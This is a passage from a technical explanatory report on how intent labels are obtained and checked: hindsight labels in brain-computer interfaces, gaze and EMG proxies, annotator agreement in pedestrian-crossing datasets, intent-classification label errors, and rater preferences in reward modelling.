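Retrospective target inference depends on those clicks. If the user wanted one key but selected its neighbour, the software labels the whole approach as an attempt to reach the neighbour. The error in the labelled direction grows as the cursor gets closer. If the cursor is heading straight for the intended key and the wrong one is 100 pixels to the side, the label is off by about 11° when the cursor is 500 pixels from the intended key, and by 45° when it is 100 pixels away. This is another reason to leave out data recorded close to the selected key.

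If the mistakes fall evenly on all sides, they partly cancel out when the software fits the new decoder. Consistent mistakes are worse. A decoder that pulls to the right makes the user hit keys to the right of the ones he wants. Those keys are then labelled as his targets, so the new decoder keeps some of the pull. Subtracting the pull separately, as Jarosiewicz and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

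Deletions can reveal some of the errors. To calculate typing speed, Jarosiewicz and colleagues counted a selection as unintended if the user deleted it. A builder could likewise discard the brain data behind deleted selections. This would also remove some good labels, because people delete a word when they think of a better one, and it would miss any mistakes the user left in the text.

The signals a person's brain produces when they see a mistake may also help identify what they want. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) used these signals in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*. Eight users watched a device move over a grid, and the system worked out what they wanted and how to read their brain signals at the same time, with no prior calibration. Moves on a grid are easier to classify as right or wrong for each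 possible target than moves on an ordinary computer screen.

If the decoder is bad enough, the user can't select anything and there are no labels to learn from. Jarosiewicz and colleagues simulated this with 80 artificial neurons, each responding most strongly to one direction of movement. They changed the preferred direction of some of the neurons at random and let the software refit the decoder. The decoder always recovered when they changed a quarter or half of the neurons, and in 17 of 20 runs when they changed three-quarters. When they changed all of them, it usually failed, but in two runs the cursor happened to reach four targets, and the labels from those targets were enough to start a recovery.

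### Inferring the target without a click

Wilson and colleagues developed a method, PRI-T, that doesn't require the user to select anything. A cursor that moves steadily towards one corner of the screen is evidence that the user wants something there, whether or not he clicks. PRI-T divides the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares and treats each square as a possible target. It infers the target from the cursor's movements using a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model for a state that changes over time and can be observed only through its effects.

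The model assumes a 99.9% chance that the user still wants the same target square after each 20-millisecond step, with the remaining 0.1% spread evenly over the other 399 squares. This gives a 95% chance that the user keeps the same target for a full second. The model also assumes that the cursor tends to head towards the target, with random errors in its direction. These errors are larger near the target, where a small change in position changes the angle a lot.

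Suppose the cursor is moving in a direction 10° away from the line to square A and 50° away from the line to square B. With moderate noise (a concentration of 2 in the distribution the model uses for angles), one step in that direction roughly doubles the odds of A over B. Five steps, which take a tenth of a second, multiply the odds by about 30. The software finds the most likely sequence of targets using evidence from before and after each moment, so these are still hindsight labels.

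The newer method also weights each example by confidence in its label, measured as the square of the highest probability. If the most likely location has a probability of 90%, the example gets a weight of 0.81; at 30%, it gets 0.09. Doubtful labels therefore have little influence on the new decoder, whereas the older method gives a mistaken click as much influence as a correct one. The weights improved the results on T5's recordings but worsened them for a second man, T11. One possible reason is that the model treats successive steps as independent evidence. Real cursor movements are smooth, so several steps in the same direction may provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

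T5 tested the method over 28 days by moving the cursor to targets at random positions. The software was not given the targets' positions, but the researchers had them and could measure how long he took to reach each target. He did consistently better with PRI-T than with either a fixed decoder that corrected only for average activity or a method that tries to match new patterns of brain activity to old ones. The evidence for everyday use is more limited. Wilson and colleagues fitted decoders to recordings from three days of T11 sending emails, reading e-books and browsing the web, then tested them on recordings with known targets. PRI-T generally did better than the older method when there was less than about 20 minutes of data, but neither did as well as a decoder fitted to the known targets.

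In simulations of weak brain signals, the older method got worse because successful selections became rare, while PRI-T was less affected. But PRI-T did poorly when Wilson and colleagues ran a badly outdated decoder on brain activity from a much later session and inferred the targets from its output. They think this is because T5 had never seen that output, so he could not react to its errors. A user who sees the cursor going the wrong way steers it back, and these corrections show where he wants it to go. The blocked pedestrian cannot make such corrections because she does not control the traffic.

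### Gaze, muscle activity and brain activity as proxies

In *HumanCOIN*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also object to using later behaviour as a stand-in for intention, because the two differ when an attempt fails or the person abandons it. They recorded proxies, which are measurable signals that carry some information about an intention. People usually look at an object before they reach for it. Their forearm muscles tense for its expected weight before they lift it. Brain activity builds up before a voluntary movement, as it did in Libet's experiments.

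HumanCOIN contains 12,500 hours of first-person video of people doing manual work in kitchens, offices, workshops and other places. It has three tiers, each adding a signal to those in the previous tier. The added signals are surface electromyography (EMG), which records muscle activity through eight electrodes on each forearm, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity from the scalp.

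| Part of the dataset | Hours | Body signals recorded | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention tier | 10,000 | None | Estimated from video |
| Exertion tier | 2,000 | EMG | Estimated from video |
| Cognition tier, moving freely | About 150 | EMG, EEG | Estimated from video |
| Cognition tier, at a fixed desk | About 350 | EMG, EEG | Measured with an eye tracker |

Wu and colleagues start from the same latent-variable formula as before, with z for the intention and o for the observations, and add an equation for the proxies:

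m = f(z, o) + noise

Here m is the value of a proxy, such as the point where a person is looking. The function f describes how her intention and surroundings produce that value, and each proxy has its own f. The equation includes the surroundings because people also look at things they don't intend to touch, such as a phone that lights up. The noise covers sensor errors and everything else that affects the signal. The function may give the same value for different intentions, since someone may look at a cup because she wants to drink or because she doesn't want to knock it over.

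Suppose a woman reaches for objects on a table, and one reach in five is for a cup. She looks at the cup before 80% of her reaches for it and before 30% of her other reaches. In 100 reaches, she looks at the cup before 16 of the 20 that are for it and before 24 of the other 80. So when she looks at the cup, the chance that she is about to reach for it is 16 in 40, or 40%. The look doubles the probability from 20%, but she is still more likely to reach for something else.

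Someone had to know what she was reaching for to calculate the 80% and 30% figures, so a proxy doesn't replace an intent label. Wu and colleagues state that the dataset contains the proxies, m, but not the intent, z. It supports a model of how people act given their surroundings and the proxies, p(a | o, m), which differs from the behaviour model, p(a | o, z).

An eye tracker measured gaze in only about 350 hours, or 2.8% of the dataset. In the rest, including all of the attention tier, another model estimated gaze from the head-camera video. This estimate is calculated from o, so it isn't a separate observation of the person and can't contain anything about the intention that the video doesn't. It may still be useful, because the gaze model has presumably learned where people look from other recordings.

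The gaze model also processes video two seconds at a time. It probably uses the whole clip to estimate gaze at each point, so its estimate for the moment before a reach may depend on frames that show the reach. If so, gaze would seem to predict the hand's movement partly because the estimate already used that movement. A builder who wants to forecast actions can avoid this by recomputing gaze from earlier frames only.

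For the hours recorded with an eye tracker, researchers can compare estimated and measured gaze in the same recording. Wu and colleagues stress that this tests only the gaze estimates, because even a perfect gaze measurement is not ground truth for intention. The people recorded also sat at a desk and kept their heads as still as they could, so the estimates may be less accurate for someone walking round a kitchen.

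The tiers also differ in whose goals they record. People in the attention tier did their normal activities without guidance. In the other two tiers, participants followed task sheets that set out the objects and the order of the steps, so most of the muscle and brain signals come from assigned intents. At the desk, participants first sat still and imagined doing the task, then carried it out. The imagined part records a plan without movement interfering with the EEG, though the plan was still assigned.

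Wu and colleagues' work rests on the premise that intention carries information about the action beyond what the observations provide, and they write that "the premise is untested". Gaze might be predictable from the scene, and the EEG might only follow the movement. The dataset could be used to test the premise by comparing predictions made with and without these signals, but they have not yet done so. Until someone does, a builder can use the signals as extra inputs to a model but has no grounds for using them as its intent labels.

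## Labels from people who watch: pedestrian crossing datasets

Researchers who film traffic can also show the video to other people and ask what each pedestrian seems to want. Unlike hindsight labels, these observer labels can mark a pedestrian as wanting to cross even if she never does. But they depend on how much viewers can tell from a few seconds of video and on how the question is worded.

### How the PIE experiment labelled 1,842 pedestrians

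Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) built *PIE*, the first large dataset of this kind, from six hours of dashboard video of downtown Toronto. They thought interviewing people on the street was infeasible, so they asked viewers of the video about each of 1,842 pedestrians who were close enough to the road to interact with the car.

Each clip showed about three seconds of traffic and usually stopped 1.5 to 3 seconds before the critical moment, so viewers did not see how the encounter ended. The first and last frames froze for four seconds while a red arrow pointed to the pedestrian. After watching once, viewers answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes), with the three points in between expressing degrees of uncertainty.

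Five people watched all 1,842 clips in a laboratory. Workers in Canada and the United States then supplied ten more answers per clip through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. In total, more than 700 people gave 27,630 answers.

Rasouli and colleagues turned the answers into a label by averaging them, rescaling the average to run from 0 to 1, and rounding it. Suppose eight of fifteen viewers answer 4 and seven answer 2. The average is 3.07, which rescales to 0.52 and rounds to 1. Fifteen definite yeses also give 1, so a model trained on the rounded labels can't learn that viewers disagreed about the first pedestrian. The unrounded score preserves that difference but doesn't distinguish doubt from disagreement. Fifteen viewers who are not sure produce a score of 0.5, and so do seven definite yeses, seven definite noes and one "not sure".

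According to these labels, 898 of the 1,842 pedestrians intended to cross but did not do so in front of the car, 512 intended to cross and did, and 430 did not intend to cross. The other two crossed although viewers had judged that they didn't want to. Some of the 898 may have crossed after the car carrying the camera had driven on. The dataset's website, York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, lists slightly different counts of 894, 519 and 429.

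The earlier *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*, also from York University, has no intention labels. It divides 686 pedestrians into 495 who cross the street and 191 who don't. Anyone who trains an intent model on this division has to treat crossing as intending to cross. In PIE, the same rule would add the 898 people who viewers thought wanted to cross but who didn't cross to the 430 who did not intend to cross. Those 898 would make up about two-thirds of the people labelled "no".

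### How closely the viewers agreed

Rasouli and colleagues had no ground truth, so they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to check whether the viewers agreed with each other. Answers vary because pedestrians differ and because viewers disagree about the same pedestrian. The ICC is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between pedestrians. It is 1 if viewers always agree, and close to 0 if the answers depend only on who is watching.

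The ICC was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 for the online workers, but both figures describe a group's average answer. A single viewer is less reliable, because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement. If r is the ICC for one viewer and R is the ICC for the average of k viewers, then

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), and so r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For the online workers, k is 10 and r is 0.93 / (10 − 9 × 0.93) = 0.93 / 1.63, or about 0.57. For the laboratory viewers, k is 5 and r is 0.97 / (5 − 4 × 0.97) = 0.97 / 1.12, or about 0.87.

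About 57% of the variation in single online answers came from the pedestrians and 43% from the viewers. Averaging ten answers divides the viewers' part by ten, to 4.3, and 57 / (57 + 4.3) gives 0.93 again. Rasouli and colleagues used different versions of the ICC for the laboratory figure of 0.87 and the online figure of 0.57. The laboratory version ignores steady differences between viewers, such as one person always answering a point higher than the rest, while the online version counts them as disagreement. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the online workers were careless.

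A builder can use the same formula to decide how many workers should judge each clip. With workers like PIE's, the average of three answers would have an ICC of 0.80 and the average of five would have 0.87. The ICC also depends on the clips, because obvious cases raise it by spreading the pedestrians out along the scale. If keeping only hard clips cut the variance between pedestrians by three-quarters, and viewers disagreed as much as before, the ICC would drop to 0.25 for one worker and 0.77 for the average of ten.

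Rasouli and colleagues found few hard clips in PIE and put the borderline cases at about 3% of the dataset. The average answer was exactly "not sure" for only ten pedestrians, who were near the kerb or already on the road but distracted, for example by a phone. Where a bus stop was close to a crossing, viewers also struggled to tell people waiting for a bus from people waiting to cross.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

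That 3% includes only the cases that viewers found doubtful. The woman at the bus stop would be one of them if viewers noticed the bus stop. If the stop were outside the picture, all fifteen might see a woman at the kerb watching the traffic, answer yes, and be wrong.

In the PIE dataset, viewers' judgments of intent can be checked only against what people did next. Viewers had judged that 512 of the 514 people who crossed in front of the car wanted to cross. Rasouli and colleagues find this reassuring, because overlooking someone who is about to step out is dangerous. But a viewer who answered yes every time would have got all 514 right. The check can't detect people whom viewers wrongly thought wanted to cross, who would be among the 898 who did not cross in front of the car.

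In *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions*, Elahi, Li and Tian (2024) gave viewers a task with right answers. They showed 70 clips of people standing or walking and asked what each person would be doing one, three or five seconds later. The person kept doing the same thing in 36 clips and changed in 34. Ten viewers answered for each clip.

One group of viewers was asked "what status do you think the pedestrian is going to be in". They predicted no change in 76% of their answers. The viewers largely agreed, with the majority predicting no change in 61 of the 70 clips, but the majority was right in only 53% of the clips and missed 29 of the 34 changes.

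Another group saw the same clips but had to say whether the person would switch, for example from standing to walking. Only 46% of their answers predicted no change, and the accuracy of the majority answer rose to 67%. Elahi and colleagues conclude that the new wording reduced status quo bias and improved the crowd's accuracy.

The wording clearly affected the answers, but the gain in accuracy is doubtful. Individual answers were right 51% of the time with the original wording and 52% with the new one. Elahi and colleagues counted a clip as correct if at least five of its ten answers were right, which includes ties. Ten people who each had an independent 52% chance of being right would meet that threshold in about 67% of clips, the same accuracy Elahi and colleagues reported.

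The task was to predict standing or walking, which is easier to define than wanting to cross. The clips also contained far more changes between the two than ordinary traffic, where it is often sensible to expect people to keep doing what they are doing. Even so, changing the wording of the question shifted the answers by 30 percentage points on the same clips. Before labelling a whole dataset, a builder should try at least two wordings on a few dozen clips, with different people answering each. If the labels differ this much, they depend heavily on the question, and adding annotators won't help.

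### Judging every frame, with reasons

PIE's question also doesn't specify when or where the pedestrian wants to cross. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024), Rasouli and Kotseruba distinguish risk from both intention and action. Risk depends on whether the pedestrian ends up in the car's way, but PIE's viewers judged only intention. They should answer yes for someone who plans to cross after the car has passed, although she poses no risk to it.

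Jing and colleagues revised their paper on the PSI dataset in 2025 for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their annotators judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross the car's path at a particular place before the car reached it. Under this definition, a pedestrian who plans to cross after the car passes is labeled as not intending to cross, at least while the car is approaching.

Jing and colleagues criticise PIE for defining intention unclearly, for not collecting reasons for the labels, and for labelling each pedestrian at only one moment. Researchers commonly copy that label to the rest of the frames, even though the pedestrian may have changed her mind between them.

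| Dataset | Source of the label | Correct label for a woman who lets the car pass, then crosses |
|---|---|---|
| JAAD | Whether she crosses | Crosses, if the video lasts long enough |
| PIE | 15 viewers, at one moment | Intends to cross |
| PSI | 9 to 24 annotators, in every frame | Does not intend to cross, while the car approaches |

The 196 encounters in PSI come from a study in which 110 drivers kept cameras in their own cars for a year and met pedestrians more than 70,000 times. Annotators identified over 3,000 encounters in which, at some moment, the car and the pedestrian would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction. Jing and colleagues chose the 196 at random from these. The selected encounters are more relevant to a braking system than a typical street scene is, and probably harder to judge.

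Seventy-four licensed US drivers, aged 19 to 77, labelled the encounters. Each 15-second video paused when the pedestrian first became visible, and the annotator chose "Cross", "Not Cross" or "Not Sure". Annotators then went through the remaining frames, marking each point where their answer changed. They had to explain each change in terms of the pedestrian, other road users, the pedestrian's goal, the road and social norms. In one encounter, a pedestrian made eye contact with the driver and gestured, and annotators inferred from this that the pedestrian meant to cross.

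These explanations can help a builder find out which cues the annotators used, but they may be as unreliable as the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave.

Jing and colleagues count more than 987,000 intention labels, one per annotator per frame. These labels form only 5,773 segments, which are unbroken stretches with the same answer. An average segment lasts about 171 frames, or nearly six seconds. Because each segment represents one judgement, the number of segments is a better measure of how much human evidence the dataset contains than the number of labels.

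Each annotator used an average of 1.2 segments per encounter. Every annotation has at least one segment, so annotators recorded no change in at least four out of five cases. This is surprising in a dataset designed to capture changes of intention. Pedestrians may change their minds less often than Jing and colleagues expected. The annotators may also have shared the bias towards expecting no change that Elahi and colleagues found. The procedure would have encouraged this bias, since annotators had to write an explanation whenever they marked a change but could leave an answer as it was without effort.

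Jing and colleagues measure disagreement as the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer. If 9 of 20 annotators choose "Cross", 7 choose "Not Cross" and 4 choose "Not Sure", the disagreement is 55%. In more than 58% of encounters, average disagreement was below 20%. But in more than 30% of encounters, disagreement rose above 50% at some point, and a single label for the whole encounter would hide these moments when no answer had a majority.

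Some of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose five annotators all decide that a woman means to cross, but switch their labels to "Cross" at different times: 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 seconds before she steps off the kerb. The majority label changes when the third annotator switches, 1.2 seconds before the step. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 metres in that time. A model trained on the earliest annotator's labels would learn to brake 0.8 seconds sooner than one trained on the majority's.

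*When Do They Cross?* (2025), a conference paper published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, examines the relationship between predicted intentions and crossing actions over time, and notes that many models assume actions directly reflect intentions. The lag between an annotator's "Cross" and the pedestrian's step is a useful measure of how much warning a watchful driver might get. It doesn't measure how long the pedestrian held the intention, because she may have decided before giving any visible sign, or after the annotator predicted she would cross.

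### Combining the answers

Most models need one training target per pedestrian or frame, and a majority vote is the simplest way to get it. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. With fifteen annotators, this rises to 95%.

A soft label keeps the proportions instead. If 12 of 20 annotators choose "Cross" and 8 choose "Not Cross", the soft label is 0.6, while a majority vote gives 1. The choice affects what a model learns. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a label q and a predicted probability p is

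loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

When the label q is 1, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a pedestrian who divided the annotators. When q is 0.6, the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67, compared with 1.85 at p = 0.99.

Jing and colleagues provide every annotator's answers, so others can calculate soft labels, but they train their own model on the majority answer and multiply the loss by the share of annotators who gave that answer. The pedestrian in this example would have 0.6 times the influence of one on whom everyone agreed, but the loss for her is still lowest at p = 1. The model therefore learns less from ambiguous pedestrians, but it isn't trained to predict intermediate probabilities for them.

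Soft labels are imprecise when there are few annotators. With nine annotators, one person's answer moves the label by 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 with 24. A soft label of 0.6 means that 60% of these annotators thought the pedestrian intended to cross, not that there is a 60% chance she did. A different group might be split differently. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that labels from US drivers may not apply in other cultures.

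Both methods give every annotator the same weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing any of the right answers. Their model treats the true label as a latent variable, z, and gives each annotator a separate error rate for each value of z. For instance, one annotator may say "Cross" for 95% of the people who intend to cross and 20% of those who don't. The probability of each true label is then

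P(z | answers) ∝ P(z) × P(answer 1 | z) × P(answer 2 | z) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to one. To estimate the error rates, the software first treats the majority vote as correct and counts how often each annotator disagrees with it. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label, then uses the new probabilities to recalculate the rates, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

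Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, and half of all pedestrians intend to cross. Ana labels a pedestrian "Cross" and the other two say "Not Cross". Ana's answer multiplies the odds of an intention to cross by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and each of the others multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. The odds are then about 8.4 to 1, or a probability of 89%, that the pedestrian intends to cross, whereas a majority vote would give "Not Cross".

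### When every annotator relies on the same cue

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed, so it multiplies their probabilities. If the mistakes are independent, annotators who often agree with the others are probably accurate. But people who watch the same video may all misread it the same way.

In a hypothetical video, 1,000 people stand at a kerb beside a bus stop. Of these, 500 want to cross and 500 are waiting for a bus. 400 of those who want to cross look up the road, and so do 200 of those waiting for the bus. Ten annotators say "Cross" if the person looks up the road and "Not Cross" otherwise, but each randomly gives the opposite answer 5% of the time.

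The software would split the people into the 600 who looked and the 400 who didn't, because this split explains the answers very well. It would label the first group "Cross" and the second "Not Cross", and estimate that each annotator is 95% accurate. But 200 of the 600 were waiting for a bus, and 100 of the 400 wanted to cross. The labels are therefore correct for only 700 of the 1,000 people, and each annotator is correct about 68% of the time. Yet the ICC for the average of all ten annotators would be about 0.98, higher than either of PIE's figures. Adding annotators who use the same cue would raise the ICC further without making the labels more accurate.

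A builder can discover the problem only with evidence from outside the video. She could interview a few hundred of the people straight after filming and compare their answers with the annotators' labels. In this example, she would find that each annotator says "Cross" for 77% of the people who want to cross and 41% of those waiting for the bus.

Using those corrected error rates in the Dawid–Skene model would not be enough. If all ten annotators say "Cross", the model multiplies the odds by 0.77 / 0.41 ten times and gets about 550 to 1. The real odds are 2 to 1, because nearly everyone who gets ten "Cross" answers looked up the road, and 400 of the 600 people who looked wanted to cross. Because the ten answers are really one piece of evidence, it is safer to treat the panel as a single annotator and use the interviews to find out how often people wanted to cross when most of the panel said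 "Cross". Here that would be about 67%.

Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't remove the problem. Jing and colleagues gave several AI models the same instructions as their annotators. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), predicted that a pedestrian would cross because "pedestrian behavior near bus stops often involves informal crossing". Newer models may judge better, but ten answers from one model are likely to share the same assumption.

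Interviews are expensive, so it makes sense to look first for cues that annotators share. The builder can blur the pedestrians' heads in some clips to hide where they are looking, then show the original and blurred versions to different annotators. If the proportion of "Cross" answers differs sharply between the two versions, the annotators were relying on where the pedestrians were looking. The builder can then concentrate the interviews on places where that cue could mislead annotators, such as bus stops and taxi ranks.

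## Labelling the intent behind written requests

People who type a request say something about what they want, but they leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Suppose a bank customer types, "How long will it take for me to get my card?" She may be thinking of ordering a card and want to know the usual delivery time, or she may have ordered one two weeks ago and want the bank to find out where it is. She knows which she meant, but the person who labels her message usually has only the text.

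Customer-service chatbots and voice assistants have traditionally handled each request by matching it to one of a fixed list of intents, such as "transfer money" or "report a lost card". The matching is done by an intent classifier, which is trained on example queries, each labelled with one intent from the list. How well the labels reflect what people want depends on who wrote the list and where the queries came from.

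### Queries written to order

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a dataset now known as CLINC150, with 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking. They first asked crowd workers to write questions and commands on a topic as if they were talking to an AI assistant, and sorted the results into intents by hand. Then they started from a chosen intent and paid workers 20 cents a task to rephrase a query or write one to fit a scenario. They ended up with 150 queries for each intent, or 22,500 in all.

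Many of these labels are therefore intents assigned to workers who did not really need a card or a flight. Someone who has just read a scenario will probably state every detail, while a real customer leaves out what seems obvious, so the workers' queries may be easier to classify than real ones.

Some workers wrote queries that matched none of the 150 intents, although the researchers had asked for one of them. Larson and colleagues kept these queries and relabelled them "out of scope", the category for requests the system can't handle. The new label fits the text but no longer records what the worker was trying to ask for. Relabelling is sensible for a system that has only the text, though a real customer who words a request badly still wants what she failed to describe.

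The researchers collected more out-of-scope queries by giving workers topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the resulting queries were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

Classifiers at the time usually chose the right intent from the list, but they often failed to detect when a query matched none of the intents on it. BERT, a language model from Google, picked the right intent for about 97% of the in-scope queries. After training on 100 out-of-scope examples, it recognised only 40% of the out-of-scope queries in the test. The best system, which needed 250 examples, recognised 66% and would have answered the other 340 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries as if they were about something else.

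Newer models may do much better on queries whose intent is not on CLINC150's list, but only a test that includes those queries can show whether they do. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) includes them, and notes that two earlier studies using language models to group CLINC150's queries left them out.

### Possible label errors in BANKING77

A longer list of intents allows finer distinctions but makes labelling harder. The company PolyAI released the BANKING77 dataset with *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020). The dataset contains 13,083 banking customer-service queries labelled with 77 intents. A copy of its documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the annotators as "N/A".

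Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, suspected label errors when their classifier did unexpectedly badly. In one case it predicted a single intent for queries whose labels covered sixteen different intents. They used two methods to search the 10,003 training queries for errors.

Ying and Thomas used two methods to find training queries that might be mislabelled. The first, confident learning, looks for labels that differ from a classifier's confident predictions. They trained a classifier on nine-tenths of the queries, had it predict labels for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every query had a prediction from a model that had not seen its label. This flagged 965 queries. The second method looked for pairs of queries that had nearly the same meaning but different labels. Software converted each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they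 flagged differently labelled pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. This flagged 590 queries, including 127 that confident learning had already found. Together, the two methods flagged 1,428 queries, or 14% of the training queries.

Some of these labels look plainly wrong. For example, "how many days processing new card?" has the label for a contactless card that isn't working. Others are harder to judge. The customer's question at the start of this section is labelled "card_arrival" in BANKING77, but "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labelled "card_delivery_estimate". Both labels could be right if one customer was waiting for a card and the other had yet to order one, but only the customers could confirm that.

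*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that error rates above 20% probably come from faulty guidelines, not careless annotators. BANKING77 has a lower error rate, but many of its flagged queries concern transfers, top-ups and card deliveries, where the categories overlap, so better guidelines might help there too.

The 1,428 queries are only suspected of being mislabelled, because Ying and Thomas left checking them by hand to later work. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people check labels that confident learning had flagged in ten other datasets, and 51% were wrong. If that rate held for the suspected errors in BANKING77, about 730 of its training queries, or 7%, would have a wrong label. A classifier that identified every customer's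 intent correctly would then score only about 93% on the training set.

Ying and Thomas removed all the flagged queries from both the training and test data, and their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. They present this as evidence that wrong labels had been hurting the classifier. It got about 1,180 of the original 10,003 queries wrong and about 650 of the remaining 8,575, a drop of 530 errors. Confident learning had flagged 965 of the removed queries because a similar classifier predicted different labels for them. Dropping those from the test could account for the whole improvement, even if every label had been correct.

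A fairer test would use the same queries to score two classifiers, one trained on the original data and one trained on the cleaned data. These queries could be a random sample whose labels people have corrected without seeing any classifier's predictions. Such a test matters because researchers still use BANKING77. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), for example, uses it at its original size of 13,083 queries.

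### Raters as stand-ins for the author

Users can ask a language-model assistant for anything, so its developers can't list the possible intents in advance. Instead, they show people a prompt with two or more answers and ask which is better. These raters don't label the intent, but they have to guess what the prompt's author wanted. For example, a rater who assumes that a bank customer is waiting for her card will prefer an answer that offers to trace it.

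*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, an early model that followed general instructions. The researchers trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and whose answers were not used to train the model, agreed 77.3% of the time.

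OpenAI's researchers also measured their own agreement in an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed with each other. Discussion can evidently lead a group to agree on one reading of a task, but this doesn't show that the person who wrote the prompt would share that reading.

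Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, for a given prompt. In the standard version, the scores determine how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 80% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

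Suppose half of the customers who ask about their card are waiting for one and half haven't ordered one. Most raters don't consider that a customer may already be waiting, so 80% of them prefer an answer that gives the usual delivery time to one that offers to trace the card. The reward model scores the delivery-time answer 1.39 higher, and an assistant trained to maximize the score will give it to everyone, including the half who need their card traced. If the customers had compared the answers themselves, they would have split evenly and the scores would have been equal.

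The developers' instructions affect the scores too. OpenAI's researchers told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when comparing answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If someone asks for help with something harmful, raters could prefer an answer under one instruction and reject it under the other. A reward model therefore represents what raters thought best for a stranger while following a developer's instructions.

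A builder can check the raters' judgments against the choices of some of the people who wrote the requests. Suppose 500 customers choose between two answers right after typing their question, and raters then judge the same pairs. If the raters agree with each other 75% of the time but with the customers only 60% of the time, they probably share assumptions that the customers don't. The builder can then find the kinds of request where the two groups disagree most and use the customers' choices for those.

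### Labels from a language model

Raters can read only a small share of the conversations that people have with assistants, so some researchers use a language model to label the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, did this for about 483,000 messages that people had sent to chatbots. They wanted to train a simulated user, which developers can use to test an assistant without recruiting people. Their six labels describe what a message does in the conversation:

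- start a new task
- amend the current task
- supply information
- repair a mistake by the assistant
- set the assistant's role or tone
- accept the answer or ask the assistant to continue

To check the labels, three experts independently labelled 1,315 of the messages without seeing the model's answers. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, matched the expert label 87.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues also had the model predict each message's label before seeing the message, using only the conversation so far and a profile of the user. These predictions were right 71.4% of the time.

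These percentages include some agreement by luck. Starting and amending tasks account for about 81% of all the messages, so even two people who labelled at random in those proportions would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 when the model could see the message and 0.60 when the model had to predict it. Their figures imply chance agreement of about 32% in the first case, so the model beat chance by 56 percentage points out of a possible 68, and 56 / 68 is 0.82. The raters in OpenAI's summarisation project, who agreed on 72% of two-way choices, would have a kappa of about 0.44.

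The 0.82 measures how well the model sorts existing messages into the experts' categories, and the 0.60 measures how well it forecasts what a user will do next. Several replies may make sense at any point in a conversation, so a wrong forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the user. The difference between the two figures indicates how much the message adds to what the model can infer from the conversation. Both figures compare the model with the experts, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so it's unclear how close the model came to human performance.

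No one asked the people who wrote the messages what they had wanted. The labels describe something closer to actions than to intentions. Someone who types "Continue" is labelled as accepting the answer, whether she likes it or has given up on getting a better one.

The "repair" label is the most informative about intent, because the user is objecting to what the assistant did. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is "That option is too expensive for the budget I mentioned." About 5% of the messages have this label. The model missed one in six of the messages that the experts had labelled as repairs. It labelled about 9% of the experts' repairs as amendments, which makes those complaints look like ordinary follow-ups. A developer who used these labels to count misunderstandings would undercount them.

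Wang and colleagues used the same model to label the training data, reward the simulated user during training and score the result, so the simulated user could have scored well by learning the model's quirks. There is little sign of this problem in the results. According to the model's labels, the simulated user wrote the requested kind of message 86.6% of the time, and human experts who labelled a sample put the figure at 87.1%. For USP, an older simulated user, the model's figure was 62.3% and the experts' was 54.9%. The automatic labels therefore ranked the two systems correctly but understated the gap between them.

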